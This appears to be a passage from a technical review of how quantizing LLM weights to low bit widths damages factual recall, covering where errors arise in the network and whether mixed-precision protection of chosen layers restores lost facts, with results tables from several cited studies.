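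To find where recall fails, Zhou and colleagues copied states from the full-precision model's residual stream into the quantized models, one token and layer at a time. At 4 bits, restoring the last subject token in an early layer recovered much of the lost probability. At 2 bits it had no effect, which indicates that the later layers could not use even a correct representation of the subject.

They also rounded progressively more layers, starting from the first, and left the rest at full precision. At 4 bits, Llama and Mistral lost most of their accuracy once the first few layers were rounded, while Qwen3 and Gemma-2 declined steadily as more layers were rounded. At 2 bits, rounding a handful of layers was enough to ruin Llama's accuracy. The table uses the facts that were still recalled at 4 bits.

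| Layers of Llama at 2 bits | Facts still right |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| First only | 65.5% |
| First two | 41.7% |
| First four | 10.7% |
| First six | 2.5% |

### Why different methods fail on the same inputs

Different quantization methods tend to damage the same inputs. Chang and colleagues compared several 3-bit and 4-bit methods on 10,000 web documents, measuring error as the rise in a document's average loss per token. Across 50 pairs of methods, the errors had a mean correlation of 0.82. The worst tenth of documents under one method also overlapped with the worst tenth under another, with an overlap index of 0.51 compared with about 0.05 by chance. If rounding errors were pure chance, the methods would damage different inputs, so the full-precision model must largely determine which inputs are damaged.

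Chang and colleagues trace this to the normalization step before each feed-forward layer:

RMSNorm(z) = z / RMS(z) ⊙ γ

Here z is the stream, RMS(z) is the square root of the average of its squared entries, and γ holds one learned weight per dimension. The step puts inputs on a similar scale. The tested models also have small γ weights for the dimensions with the most extreme values, so the larger of two inputs can become the smaller one after this step.

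Suppose γ is (0.1, 1, 1, 1), and compare the streams (20, 2, 2, 2) and (4, 2, 2, 2), whose lengths are 20.3 and 5.3. Normalization turns the longer stream into (0.20, 0.20, 0.20, 0.20), with a length of 0.39, and the shorter one into (0.15, 0.76, 0.76, 0.76), with a length of 1.32. The next matrix multiplies these vectors, so a typical error in its weights causes an output error about three times as large for the shorter stream, and the layer then adds that larger error to the shorter stream.

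The measurements fit this account. When a document's residual stream had a smaller norm in the last layer of the original model, 3-bit quantization tended to degrade the model's performance on that document more. The average correlations were between −0.66 and −0.80 for the four models tested. Within most upper layers, larger normalized inputs were also associated with larger errors in the feed-forward output.

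Next, Chang and colleagues looked for the source of the errors in the 1,000 most affected documents. In Mistral-Nemo, which has 40 layers, the 3-bit version's predictions began to diverge clearly from the original's around layer 33, mostly because of errors that had built up in earlier layers. Restoring the last seven layers to 16 bits lowered perplexity only from 8.67 to 8.05, compared with 5.60 for the original.

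Replacing activations had much larger effects. Chang and colleagues rounded each model's weights to 3 bits with AWQ. Then, in the upper half of each model, they overwrote the output of one component with its full-precision version and measured perplexity on the same documents.

| Output replaced | Llama-3-8B | Mistral-Nemo-12B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.68 | 8.67 |
| Attention | 9.27 | 7.61 |
| Up projection | 9.97 | 12.49 |
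| Gate | 6.42 | 6.13 |
| Whole feed-forward layer | 5.95 | 6.05 |
| Full-precision model | 5.62 | 5.60 |

Substituting clean outputs from the gate removed most of the damage, nearly as much as substituting clean outputs from the whole layer. Substituting clean outputs from the up-projection helped little in Llama and made Mistral worse, perhaps because they no longer matched the noisy gate outputs that multiply them.

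In a follow-up test, giving the gate weights clean inputs helped much more than giving them more bits. With another 3-bit method, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 11.02. Restoring all gate weights to 16 bits lowered it only to 10.45, whereas leaving them at 3 bits and giving them clean inputs lowered it to 6.53. This suggests that the gates' errors came mainly from distorted inputs, like those of the exact matrix that received a distorted key for France.

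The comparison is somewhat uneven because a clean input includes the full-precision model's entire computation up to that layer, while a more accurate weight matrix only removes the errors that matrix would add. Changing the precision of the upper layers could not produce such inputs. The result also comes from predicting web text at 3 bits, so it may not hold for facts at 4 bits.

### Which facts and neurons lose most

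*Through a Compressed Lens* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested factual recall directly. It compared GPTQ, AWQ, and the 4-bit and 8-bit formats of the bitsandbytes software library on 9,696 questions from LRE, a set of facts such as a company's chief executive or a person's mother.

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 63.3% | 73.1% | 77.6% |
| 8 bits, bitsandbytes | 63.0% | 73.1% | 77.0% |
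| 8 bits, GPTQ | 63.2% | 73.0% | not tested |
| 4 bits, bitsandbytes | 60.7% | 70.3% | 72.2% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 60.6% | 70.6% | 71.8% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 60.1% | 25.2% | 71.4% |

The table lists Llama's GPTQ version as 4-bit. Wang and colleagues label it 8-bit in their results but 4-bit in their list of models, and its score is more consistent with 4-bit quantization.

Quantizing to 8 bits barely reduced accuracy, and 4-bit quantization usually lowered it by 2 to 6 points. The losses were larger for relations that the model recalled less accurately to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B named every capital city correctly at every precision, but its accuracy at naming people's mothers fell from 39% to 32–34% at 4 bits. Wang and colleagues also conclude that smaller models lose more accuracy. The results for the two Qwen models hardly support this, since the 7B model lost 2.5 to 3.2 points at 4 bits and the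 14B model lost 2.5 to 2.8 with two of the three methods.

The third method lowered the 14B model's score to 25.2%, and to 2% on questions about chief executives. The cause is probably a fault in the software or the prompting, because the same 4-bit model did nearly as well as the original on a second test, TwoHop-Fact. In this test, a prompt such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is" requires the model to identify Stevie Wonder and then name his mother. Separate prompts ask for the singer (the first hop) and for Stevie Wonder's mother (the second hop).

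| | First hop | Second hop | Combined question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, full precision | 25.0% | 39.1% | 20.6% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 22.1% | 38.9% | 18.1% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 22.3% | 37.4% | 19.6% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, full precision | 35.2% | 40.5% | 24.7% |
| 4 bits, AWQ | 24.7% | 35.6% | 21.8% |
| 4 bits, GPTQ | 32.2% | 45.2% | 23.3% |

Wang and colleagues report that quantization reduced first-hop accuracy by as much as 30.08% and second-hop accuracy by 4.25% on average. The 30.08% figure roughly matches the 14B model's fall from 35.2% to 24.7% with AWQ, a drop of 10.5 percentage points, or about 30% of the starting accuracy. The difference between hops could be another case of quantization disrupting weaker knowledge more easily, since the models knew fewer of the first-hop answers at full precision. It does not show that quantization harms an earlier stage of reasoning more than a later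 one, because each hop has its own prompt.

Other results from this test look unreliable. The 4-bit and 8-bit bitsandbytes versions of each Qwen model have identical scores to two decimal places in all three columns, which suggests that the same version may have been run twice. Llama-3-8B scored 7.8% on the first hop at full precision but more than 22% after GPTQ or AWQ, and rounding is very unlikely to triple a model's knowledge. Wang and colleagues conclude that bitsandbytes preserves recall best and that quantization can sometimes improve recall, but these figures don't reliably support either conclusion.

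They also measured where support for the right answer weakened, by applying Yu and Ananiadou's neuron score to four relations with notable losses. They took the 300 highest-scoring feed-forward neurons of the original model and used the lowest of their scores as a threshold. Fewer neurons exceeded this threshold after quantization, with the largest reductions in the last layers.

In Qwen2.5-7B, the total attention and feed-forward contributions per layer both fell most in the final two layers. In Llama-3-8B, they fell in the middle-to-late layers and rose in the final ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that quantization mainly degrades information stored in the last layers. The Llama results do not fit that conclusion, and even for Qwen, they assume that a drop in a layer's contribution shows where the damage began.

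### Where the damage sits

The evidence on where rounding errors disturb recall points to early layers in Llama and Mistral (Zhou), to noise arriving at the gates (Chang) and to late layers (Wang). These findings are mostly compatible because the experiments measure different things. Errors in the residual stream can make a late neuron contribute less even if its own weights have no rounding error. Late layers can therefore show the largest loss without causing it, as Chang and colleagues also found when they restored late layers to 16 bits.

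Zhou and colleagues come closest to measuring causes, because they round weights progressively and then check the model's answers. Their results suggest that the early layers are the main source of errors in Llama and Mistral, and keeping the first two layers at 8 bits did recover many of the lost facts. In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, the results don't point to a single location.

Zhou and colleagues also rounded one component at a time throughout the model. The table shows how many facts each model lost at 4 bits but still got right when only that component was rounded.

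| Rounded to 4 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward matrices | 38.0% | 43.8% | 49.3% | 54.1% |
| All attention matrices | 53.9% | 61.9% | 46.9% | 52.3% |
| Gate and up projections | 70.7% | 86.6% | 63.6% | 50.7% |
| Down projection | 49.6% | 45.8% | 64.2% | 70.0% |
| Value projection (attention) | 54.4% | 65.7% | 69.0% | 61.1% |

The fully rounded model gets all of these facts wrong by definition, so only comparisons within a column mean much. Feed-forward layers were more sensitive than attention in Llama and Mistral, but the two were about equally sensitive in Qwen3 and Gemma-2. In Llama, attention has less than a quarter as many weights as the feed-forward layers, so rounding it does more harm per weight.

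The value projection determines what information an attention head copies from the tokens it attends to. In Llama, rounding it did nearly as much harm as rounding the down projection, which has fourteen times as many weights. Extra bits for the value projection could therefore preserve more facts than the same memory used for feed-forward layers. The value projection's importance also fits the three-stage account of recall, in which attention has to carry the answer from the subject to the end of the prompt.

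### Erased or outcompeted

When a model loses a fact at 4 bits, the fact may be gone from the weights, or it may still be there but another answer has become more probable. The right answer still ranks high, which suggests the second explanation. Results from the logit lens, which applies the final matrix to the residual stream after each layer to show which word is most probable at that point, also support it. Zhou and colleagues found that on lost facts, the right answer still gained probability in the middle and late layers of the 4-bit models, though less than in the originals, and another word then overtook it.

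The rank is weaker evidence than it looks, because two of the four relations used to measure it have countries as answers. A model that has lost the fact of where a person is from might still rank the right country in its top five based on the person's name.

The copying experiment is more persuasive. Early states mostly identify the subject, so if restoring one recovers the answer, the later 4-bit layers must still be able to supply the fact. This corresponds to using the wrong key in the two-fact matrix while the stored pairs are intact.

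Competition is also visible in the wrong answers models give. Wang and Bagci (2026), in *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression*, damaged eight models in seven ways, including GPTQ and pruning. Depending on the model, 62% to 100% of the cities wrongly named as capitals were more common than the correct answer in a large sample of web text. The models could also still choose an answer from a list after they could no longer write it.

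A similar pattern appears when the facts are in the prompt. *Compress and Forget* (2026) gave models a series of updates to the same item and asked for the latest value. The models returned an outdated value in 21.5% of trials at full precision and 24.6% at 4 bits. The paper takes this as evidence against general noise, but noise could produce the same result if outdated values are the closest competitors to the correct one.

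Sathyanarayanan and Xu (2026), in *Perplexity Ranks Activation Quantisers but Understates What They Remove*, argue that rounding removes knowledge. They rounded activations, not weights, to 4 bits and asked four models 2,000 trivia questions. With the best settings, each model lost 139 to 164 correct answers and gained 44 to 58. They reason that noise would have made the losses and gains more equal.

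Noise rarely produces a right answer to an open question, so it could still explain why losses outnumber gains. The gains may be more revealing. Rounding cannot add a fact to a model, so apart from lucky guesses, the original model must have stored the newly correct answers but ranked other answers above them.

However, a narrow lead over the best wrong option is not enough to explain which right answers a model loses. In Wang and Bagci's tests on capitals and school science, the size of that lead barely predicted whether a fact would survive compression (correlations of 0.09 to 0.13). How well the fact had survived random damage, such as noise added to the weights, predicted it much better (0.58 to 0.71). Sathyanarayanan and Xu similarly found that a model's confidence in an answer did little to predict its loss once they accounted for how many of the other three models could answer the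 question. The odds of loss fell by about half for each additional model that could.

So both the lead and the noise must differ between facts. Perhaps many neurons and layers contribute to recalling a widely known fact, and their errors partly cancel, while a rare fact depends on only a few. If so, σ in the formula would be larger for rare facts, and rounding could disrupt the recall of a fact even if the original model gave it a high probability.

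Wang and Bagci's results also help explain why compression seemed to spare obscure facts on PopQA, which sorts questions by how common their subject is. For questions about capitals, whether a model still recalled the fact after compression depended on how common the answer was, and how common the country was had no separate effect.

In *Do Compressed LLMs Forget Knowledge?*, Hoang, Cho and colleagues (2023) tested whether compression makes a model forget facts or only displaces them. They reasoned that a learned prompt should bring back displaced facts, whereas forgotten facts would require new weights. On a 3-bit Llama-7B, learned prompts raised TriviaQA accuracy from 33.0% to 36.4%, while the best version with added weights reached 34.9%. They concluded that the facts were displaced. But they trained the prompts on about 41 million tokens of text, which might have raised the uncompressed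 model's score too, so the gain may not come from recovered facts.

Applying Calderon and colleagues' passage-completion test to the facts that a model loses at 4 bits would be more direct than any of these experiments.

The distinction matters less for models that collapse at 2 bits. When Zhou and colleagues fed accurate states into 2-bit layers, the output stopped resembling the original almost immediately. Traces of a fact may remain in such weights, but the model cannot use them, even with better inputs or a few protected layers.

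## Giving more bits to whole feed-forward layers

Keeping every feed-forward layer at 8 bits takes almost as much memory as keeping the whole model at 8 bits, so a useful scheme has to choose a few layers. Extra bits in the right layers can restore many of the facts that a model loses at 4 bits, but the layers that benefit most are often not the ones that interpretability methods identify. In the most direct comparison, rounding the whole model more finely was a better use of the same memory.

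### What the extra bits cost

In each block of Llama-3-8B, the gate, up and down projections have 4,096 × 14,336 weights each, or 176.2 million together. The attention matrices have 41.9 million. The feed-forward layers therefore hold about 81% of the weights in the blocks. If k of the 32 feed-forward layers get 8 bits and everything else gets 4, the average is

bits per weight = 4 + 4 × 0.81 × k/32

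The table applies this to the 7.0 billion weights in the blocks. It leaves out the vocabulary matrices and the storage for steps and zero points.

| Feed-forward layers at 8 bits | Average bits per weight | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | 3.5 GB |
| 1 of 32 | 4.1 | 3.6 GB |
| 5 of 32 | 4.5 | 3.9 GB |
| 16 of 32 | 5.6 | 4.9 GB |
| All 32 | 7.2 | 6.3 GB |
| All 32, with attention at 8 bits too | 8.0 | 7.0 GB |

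Protecting all the feed-forward layers makes little sense given how much memory it takes. With another 0.7 gigabytes, a developer could keep attention at 8 bits as well, and good 8-bit models lose almost nothing. Protecting five layers adds only 13% to the memory, which is reasonable if they are the right five. Keeping the protected layers at 16 bits instead of 8 triples the extra memory.

### Recovering facts lost at 4 bits

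The most direct evidence on facts comes from *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse*, which examined facts that four models could recall at full precision but not after GPTQ rounded their weights to 4 bits. In Llama and Mistral, rounding the first few blocks caused most of the damage, so Zhou and colleagues kept the first two blocks, including attention, at 8 bits. In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, where no location stood out, they gave extra precision to weights with high kurtosis, a measure of how far the most extreme values lie from the rest.

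The last column shows what share of the facts still correct at 4 bits the model would have to get wrong after the repair to cancel the repair's gain. It is calculated from the number of facts in each test.

| Model | Average bits | Lost facts regained | New losses that would cancel the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4.25 | 67.9% | 25% |
| Mistral-7B | 4.25 | 66.9% | 9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 40.2% | 6% |
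| Gemma-2-9B | 4.1 | 33.9% | 5% |

These are large gains for little memory, but the test is biased in favour of the repair. Zhou and colleagues selected only facts that the 4-bit model got wrong, so the score started at 0% and any change to the model could only raise it. For example, switching Llama from GPTQ to AWQ recovered 28% of the same facts without any extra bits. The 8-bit blocks did much better, so the extra precision probably helped, but it can't account for the full 68%.

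The results also leave out facts that the 4-bit model got right and the repaired model got wrong. Llama probably had few of these, since the repair moves the model closer to the original. But in Gemma-2, new errors on one in twenty of the remaining facts would have cancelled the improvement.

The paper also reports no control in which two randomly chosen blocks get the same extra bits. The earlier test, which rounded more and more blocks from the bottom up, gives some reason to prefer the first two blocks in Llama and Mistral, but it does not show how much worse another pair would do.

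Zhou and colleagues then added a second repair that needs no extra memory for weights. They found the layer whose predictions were most confident and multiplied its word scores by a constant, to stop other words from overtaking the right answer in late layers. Together, the two repairs recovered 75.2% of the lost facts in Llama, 81.3% in Mistral, 79.9% in Qwen3 and 64.1% in Gemma-2.

For Qwen3, amplification therefore contributed as much as the extra precision. This supports the view that many facts lost at 4 bits are still in the weights. But the constant ranged from 2 in Gemma-2 to 9 in Mistral. If the researchers tuned it on the same facts they tested, amplification might help less on new ones. Amplifying a confident intermediate guess could also turn some correct answers into wrong ones, which this test would again miss.

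None of these kinds of protection rescued the models at 2 bits, and neither did EoRA, which adds a compact correction to each compressed matrix.

### Two blocks against every feed-forward layer

Zhou and colleagues' test, which rounded one component at a time, comes close to a full test of the proposed remedy. Rounding only attention protects every feed-forward layer, so the result shows how many lost facts complete protection would save. The table compares this with the two-block repair. The extra memory is calculated from the matrix sizes, which are the same in both models.

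| Kept above 4 bits | Extra bits per weight | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All feed-forward layers, at 16 bits | 9.7 | 53.9% | 61.9% |
| All attention layers, at 16 bits | 2.3 | 38.0% | 43.8% |
| First two blocks, at 8 bits | 0.25 | 67.9% | 66.9% |

Keeping two blocks at 8 bits preserved more facts than keeping every feed-forward layer at 16 bits, and it used about a fortieth of the extra memory. The most likely reason is that it also protects early attention and stops errors before they reach the other 30 blocks. Even exact feed-forward layers receive distorted inputs when early attention is inexact.

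In Qwen3 and Gemma-2, attention and feed-forward layers were about equally fragile, but protecting attention takes less memory because it has less than a quarter of the weights.

Apart from the value projection, however, Llama's attention tolerated rounding well. Rounding only the query and key projections, which determine which tokens a head attends to, made the model lose about 10% of these facts, and rounding only the output projection made it lose 11%. A scheme that treats attention as one unit would therefore give most of its extra bits to matrices that hardly need them.

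Keeping all of Llama's feed-forward layers at 16 bits did not make up for 2-bit attention either. Llama retained only 9.4% of these facts in that configuration, and none with 16-bit attention and 2-bit feed-forward layers. It had already lost these facts at 4 bits, so it might retain more of the facts that survive 4-bit quantization.

### Protecting the layers that patching picks out

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, tested directly whether interpretability can tell developers where to put extra bits. They studied nine models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters on 22 tasks, using 200 questions per task. They first rounded each model to 4 bits with round-to-nearest, using one step for each whole row. Then they raised one block at a time to 8 bits and calculated

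recovery = (score with that block at 8 bits − score at 4 bits) / (score with all blocks at 8 bits − score at 4 bits)

Llama-3-8B, for example, scored 0.456 at 4 bits and 0.561 at 8 bits. Raising the precision of its second block alone recovered 43.7% of the difference, which corresponds to a score of about 0.502.

They compared these recoveries with the results of activation patching, in which the feed-forward layers of the first and last blocks appeared to decide the models' predictions. The table shows that protecting these two blocks usually did not restore much of the lost score, which suggests that patching is not a good guide to rounding damage.

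| Model | First and last blocks at 8 bits | Best single block at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 2.2% | 43.7% (second) |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% | 36.5% (second) |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11.2% | 29.5% (second) |
| Mistral-7B | 55.5% | 50.9% (last) |
| Qwen3-8B | 12.9% | 39.7% (fifth) |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21.6% | 14.9% (third) |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.8% | 4.7% (first) |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | −4.1% | 3.9% (third) |
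| OpenLLaMA-3B | 16.3% | 9.2% (seventh) |

In six of the nine models, protecting the two blocks recovered at most 13% of the loss. In Llama-3-8B, patching missed the best block by only one position, yet protecting the second block recovered twenty times as much as protecting the first and last together. The two-block repair by Zhou and colleagues included this second block, which may explain why it worked so well in a closely related model.

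Two other signals did no better. One was how much rounding changed the activity of a model's attention heads on each task. Tasks with larger changes lost more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but the correlation fell to 0.05 when Hu and Ramachandran compared tasks of the same type within the same model. The other was the spread of the weights in each block, which identified the best block in the Llama models but not in Mistral or the Qwen3 models.

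The damage was also spread across many blocks. When Hu and Ramachandran protected the best blocks together, they needed about 20% of a model's blocks to recover half of the loss, 49% to recover three quarters, and 73% to recover nine tenths. Qwen3-8B was the exception, since protecting its three best blocks recovered nearly all of the loss. The damage was not concentrated this way in the other Qwen models, so a developer could not have predicted the exception from the model family.

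### Finer groups at the same cost

Even if giving one block more bits recovers 40% of the loss, the same memory might recover more elsewhere. One alternative is to use smaller groups, each with its own step, throughout the model. In tests by Hu and Ramachandran, going from one group per row to groups of 128 weights added 0.146 bits per weight. In a model with 32 blocks, that much memory would be enough to raise about 1.2 blocks from 4 bits to 8.

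They compared the two options on eight models. OpenLLaMA dropped out because the width of its feed-forward layers is not divisible by 128.

| Model | Best blocks at 8 bits | Groups of 128 everywhere |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.7% | 78.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 54.9% | 76.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9% | 66.9% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 17.2% | 64.9% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 36.7% | 62.9% |
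| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 3.4% | 41.1% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.8% | 33.4% |

Finer groups beat protected blocks in every model, by 21 to 52 percentage points. The comparison favoured the protected blocks, because Hu and Ramachandran chose them using the same questions they used to score the models. Blocks chosen on one set of questions and tested on another would probably do worse. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the tasks, finer groups stayed ahead in at least 95% of the resamples for each of the eight models.

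Small mistakes in counting memory would not change the result for seven of the models. To match the finer groups, block protection would have needed between 5.2 and 6.3 bits per weight, instead of about 4.2. For Qwen3-8B, a budget only 0.05 bits larger would have produced a tie. Protecting two blocks recovered 88% of that model's loss, more than groups of 128 did, but used about 0.22 extra bits. A comparison at that budget would also have to include still smaller groups, which the study did not test.

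The result has limited relevance to real deployments because the baseline used one step per row, which is cruder than current practice, where groups of 128 are already common. Llama-3-8B scored 0.556 at full precision, 0.456 with one step per row, 0.538 with groups of 128 and 0.548 with AWQ. An ordinary 4-bit model therefore already avoids most of the damage that finer groups repaired. The result shows that developers should adopt groups of 128 before protecting blocks, but it doesn't establish where any further bits should go.

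The study gave more bits to whole blocks and did not test feed-forward layers separately. This probably makes little difference to the memory budget, since in Llama-3-8B the extra memory used for 1.2 blocks would be enough for 1.4 feed-forward layers. The study also tested no models above 8 billion parameters, and the smallest models' recoveries were close to the noise in the scores.

For hallucination, a more serious limitation is that the recovery score averages many abilities. Only two of the 22 tasks, a set of Jeopardy questions and one drawn from Wikidata, test what Hu and Ramachandran call factual retrieval. If rounding damaged all 22 tasks equally and protecting one block fully repaired only those two, the block's recovery score would be just 9%. Some blocks with low recovery scores could therefore matter for facts.

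The patching results also differ from causal tracing of facts in GPT-2 XL, which pointed to middle feed-forward layers at the last word of the subject. Patching here pointed to both ends of the network, so the failure of the first and last blocks doesn't test layers chosen with ROME's method. But the block-by-block search did cover the middle of each network, and no middle block ranked first in any of the Llama models.

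### Why an important layer may not need extra bits

A layer can be essential to an answer and still tolerate rounding well. Yoshida and Ichikawa (2026), in *Beyond Scalar Sensitivity*, estimate the harm from rounding a matrix with a formula whose simplified form is

harm ∝ Σ bᵢ × aⱼ × (Δwᵢⱼ)²

Here Δwᵢⱼ is the rounding error in the weight that connects input j to output i. The factor aⱼ is the average squared size of that input, and bᵢ measures how strongly an error in that output affects the model's loss.

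Suppose one weight has b = 10 and a = 1, another has b = 1 and a = 100, and both have a squared rounding error of 0.01. The first adds 0.1 to the harm and the second adds 1.0. Extra bits would therefore reduce the harm more if they went to the second weight, even though its output matters only a tenth as much.

Of these factors, causal tracing comes closest to measuring b, but only for a very large change. It doesn't measure how large the inputs are or how accurately the weights round. Another shortcut, reconstruction error, is the difference between the original and rounded weights, so it covers only Δw. Hu and Ramachandran found that in Qwen3-8B, the three blocks that recovered nearly all of the lost score accounted for only about 7% of that error.

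Even b, a and Δw do not capture how errors in different layers combine. Houache, Traonmilin and Aujol (2026), in *Layerwise Error Attribution for Fast and Robust Mixed-Precision Post-Training Quantization*, separate the error after a layer into two parts:

error after layer = W × (error before layer) + (W − W′) × (input from the quantized model)

W is the original matrix and W′ is the rounded one, so extra bits shrink only the second part. Houache and colleagues tested their allocation method on image models, but the equation holds for any layer that multiplies its input by a matrix. It also shows why an early layer can be worth extra bits even if it contributes little to the answer directly, since its errors carry into every later layer.

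In *When Reasoning Meets Compression*, Zhang, Kwek and colleagues (2025) used attribution patching to rank the matrices of R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a model trained to reason in writing. Attribution patching uses gradients to estimate the result of activation patching. They then rounded one matrix at a time to 3 bits with round-to-nearest and measured average accuracy on three reasoning tests.

| Only matrix at 3 bits | Rank by importance | Average accuracy |
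|---|---|---|
| None | | 65.2% |
| Up projection, last block | Highest in the model | 48.9% |
| Gate projection, last block | Second in its block | 54.2% |
| Value projection, last block | Lowest in its block | 63.6% |
| Up projection, second-to-last block | Second among up projections | 55.9% |
| Up projection, first block | Lowest among up projections | 50.5% |

The ranking correctly identified which of the five matrices did the most damage when rounded. But rounding the first block's up projection, which it ranked lowest, did almost as much damage. On the mathematics test it did more, cutting accuracy to 6.7%, compared with 20.0% for the top-ranked matrix. A developer who followed the ranking would have left that up projection unprotected.

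### Dividing bits between layers

Most methods for dividing bits between layers treat the task as a packing problem. Each matrix has a few possible precisions, and each precision takes up a certain amount of memory and does an estimated amount of harm. Software looks for the combination with the least total estimated harm that fits the memory limit. Houache and colleagues note that 36 layers with six options each allow about 10²⁸ combinations, which is too many to test.

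Yoshida and Ichikawa derive the ideal division for a simplified case in which precision can take any value:

bits for matrix 1 − bits for matrix 2 = ½ × log₂(sensitivity per weight of matrix 1 / sensitivity per weight of matrix 2)

Sensitivity uses the same harm formula, and dividing by the number of weights matters because a larger matrix takes more memory to protect. Each additional bit halves the rounding error and quarters its square. A matrix should therefore get one more bit per weight than another if its weights are four times as sensitive, and four more bits, such as 8 instead of 4, only if they are 256 times as sensitive.

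Feed-forward layers as a group fall far short of that. In the Llama test by Zhou and colleagues, rounding them did less harm per weight than rounding attention. Lost facts are a different measure from the harm in the formula, and 4 bits may be too coarse for the formula to hold exactly, but these differences are far too small to close the gap. Only particular feed-forward layers, or particular weights in them, could justify such a large difference in precision.

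Methods that separately estimate the harm from quantizing each layer also miss how errors interact. Yoshida and Ichikawa tried adding interactions between neighbouring layers to the packing problem and found no real improvement. They instead solve the problem without interactions first, then swap bits between matrices and check each swap against the quantized model's actual loss. This gave lower perplexity than methods that summarize each matrix in one number, especially below 3 bits.

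*CoopQ* (2025) accounts for interactions between blocks by quantizing them in many random orders and averaging how much the loss rises when each block's turn comes. It then gives each block either 2 or 4 bits. When *MixQuant* (2026) compared seven methods at an equal 3 gigabytes, this approach came last, with an average accuracy of 55.2% in one setting and 52.5% in another. MixQuant's own method scored 61.7% and 61.5%. Developers often tune their own method more carefully than its rivals, so the ranking needs outside confirmation, but the choice of which layers get more bits clearly affects accuracy even when total memory is fixed.

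### Where extra bits have helped

Several studies agree that early blocks in Llama models need more precision. *OneComp* (2026) found that a few sensitive matrices dominated the error when it rounded Llama-3-8B to 4 bits with one step size per channel. An activation-aware method gave more bits to the down projection in layer 1, where some activations were extremely large. Unusually influential single weights, known as super weights, may partly explain this.

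Kogan (2025), in *Is (Selective) Round-To-Nearest Quantization All You Need?*, raised varying numbers of blocks from 4-bit to 8-bit precision, starting from the beginning, middle or end of the network. Perplexity improved fastest when the added precision started with early blocks in the smaller Llama models, middle blocks in Llama-3.1-405B, and late blocks in two models from other families. So a fixed rule such as "protect the early layers" would fail on some models.

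The most striking result came from Llama-3.1-70B, which has 80 blocks. Kogan kept the first block's feed-forward layer and most of its attention weights at 8 bits, which raised the model's average by less than 0.05 bits per weight.

| Llama-3.1-70B | Average of six tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 71.67% | 3.94 |
| 4 bits, round-to-nearest | 70.46% | 8.19 |
| The same, with most of the first block at 8 bits | 71.55% | 4.91 |
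| 4 bits, AWQ | 71.54% | 4.58 |

Keeping one block at 8 bits restored nearly all of the lost accuracy and reversed most of the rise in perplexity. But AWQ did equally well on the tests and had better perplexity without keeping any block at 8 bits, so the protected block mainly made up for the weakness of simple rounding.

Results for Llama-3.1-8B were similar. Kogan raised most of the first quarter of its blocks to 8 bits, which added about 0.9 bits per weight on average. The average score rose from 64.32% to 64.93%, while AWQ reached 65.30% at 4 bits. Kogan concludes that this level of protection matches or beats GPTQ and AWQ in every model tested, but the 8B model with this protection scored slightly below both.

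None of these tests required models to recall obscure facts. *You Had One Job* (LeVi, Lapid and colleagues, 2025) comes closer because it chooses which layers get more bits for particular tasks, including answering trivia questions from TriviaQA. One of its methods adds noise to each block's output and measures how far the model's predictions shift. It gives 8 bits to the quarter of the blocks with the largest shifts and 4 bits to the rest.

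On Gemma-2-9B, this version answered 61.0% of the trivia questions correctly, compared with 52.6% for GPTQ and 62.1% at full precision. The gain over GPTQ is large, but the two versions did not use the same average number of bits. Keeping a quarter of the blocks at 8 bits brings the mixed version's average to about 5, while GPTQ used 4. The paper nevertheless lists the mixed version as slightly smaller, probably because the two sizes were calculated differently for some parts of the model, such as the vocabulary matrices.

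The results for other models are harder to interpret. The same method scored 1.3% on Qwen2.5-3B, below GPTQ at 7.2% and AWQ at 9.7%. Qwen2-7B scored 0.7% at full precision but 14.8% after AWQ. Rounding cannot add thousands of facts to a model, so the exact-match scoring must have depended heavily on how the models worded their answers.

In a separate test on a Llama-3.1 model, LeVi and colleagues used hidden states to choose which layers got more bits. The mixed-precision version scored 57.0%, compared with 53.4% for AWQ with general calibration data and 57.9% at full precision. Calibrating AWQ on trivia questions raised its score to 55.7%. This change in calibration data achieved more than half of the mixed-precision version's improvement without extra bits for the weights.

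### The missing test of layers located by tracing

No published study appears to have used ROME's causal tracing to locate layers, kept their feed-forward weights at higher precision and counted the resulting factual errors. Zhang and colleagues ran the closest experiment that used interpretability to choose a feed-forward layer. They rounded R1-Distill-Llama-8B to 3 bits with AWQ but kept the last block's feed-forward layer, which holds about 2% of the model's weights, at 16 bits because their importance scores suggested that AWQ damaged it too much.

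Average accuracy on the three reasoning tests rose from 46.0% to 52.6%. The model also answered MuSiQue questions, which require several facts, without access to documents. There, exact matches rose only from 0% to 1%, and the partial-match score rose from 3.50 to 3.62. Zhang and colleagues suggest that knowledge depends on the number of weights, which extra precision does not change. A simpler explanation is that this model had little relevant knowledge to protect, since even at full precision it got no exact matches and a partial-match score of only 4.43.

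Protecting the layer also added about 0.33 bits per weight, more than twice Hu and Ramachandran's budget. Zhang and colleagues did not test using the same memory for smaller groups or for another layer. The gain in reasoning therefore shows that the extra bits helped, but not that choosing the layer by importance score was the best way to use them.

Giving extra bits to layers chosen by tracing may help only moderately. Hase and colleagues found that tracing was a poor guide even to which layer to edit, and rounding is less like tracing than editing is. Still, tracing often picks out early feed-forward layers in Llama models, and extra precision has helped those models most in early blocks. A trial could therefore succeed because the chosen layers are early, even if tracing adds nothing.

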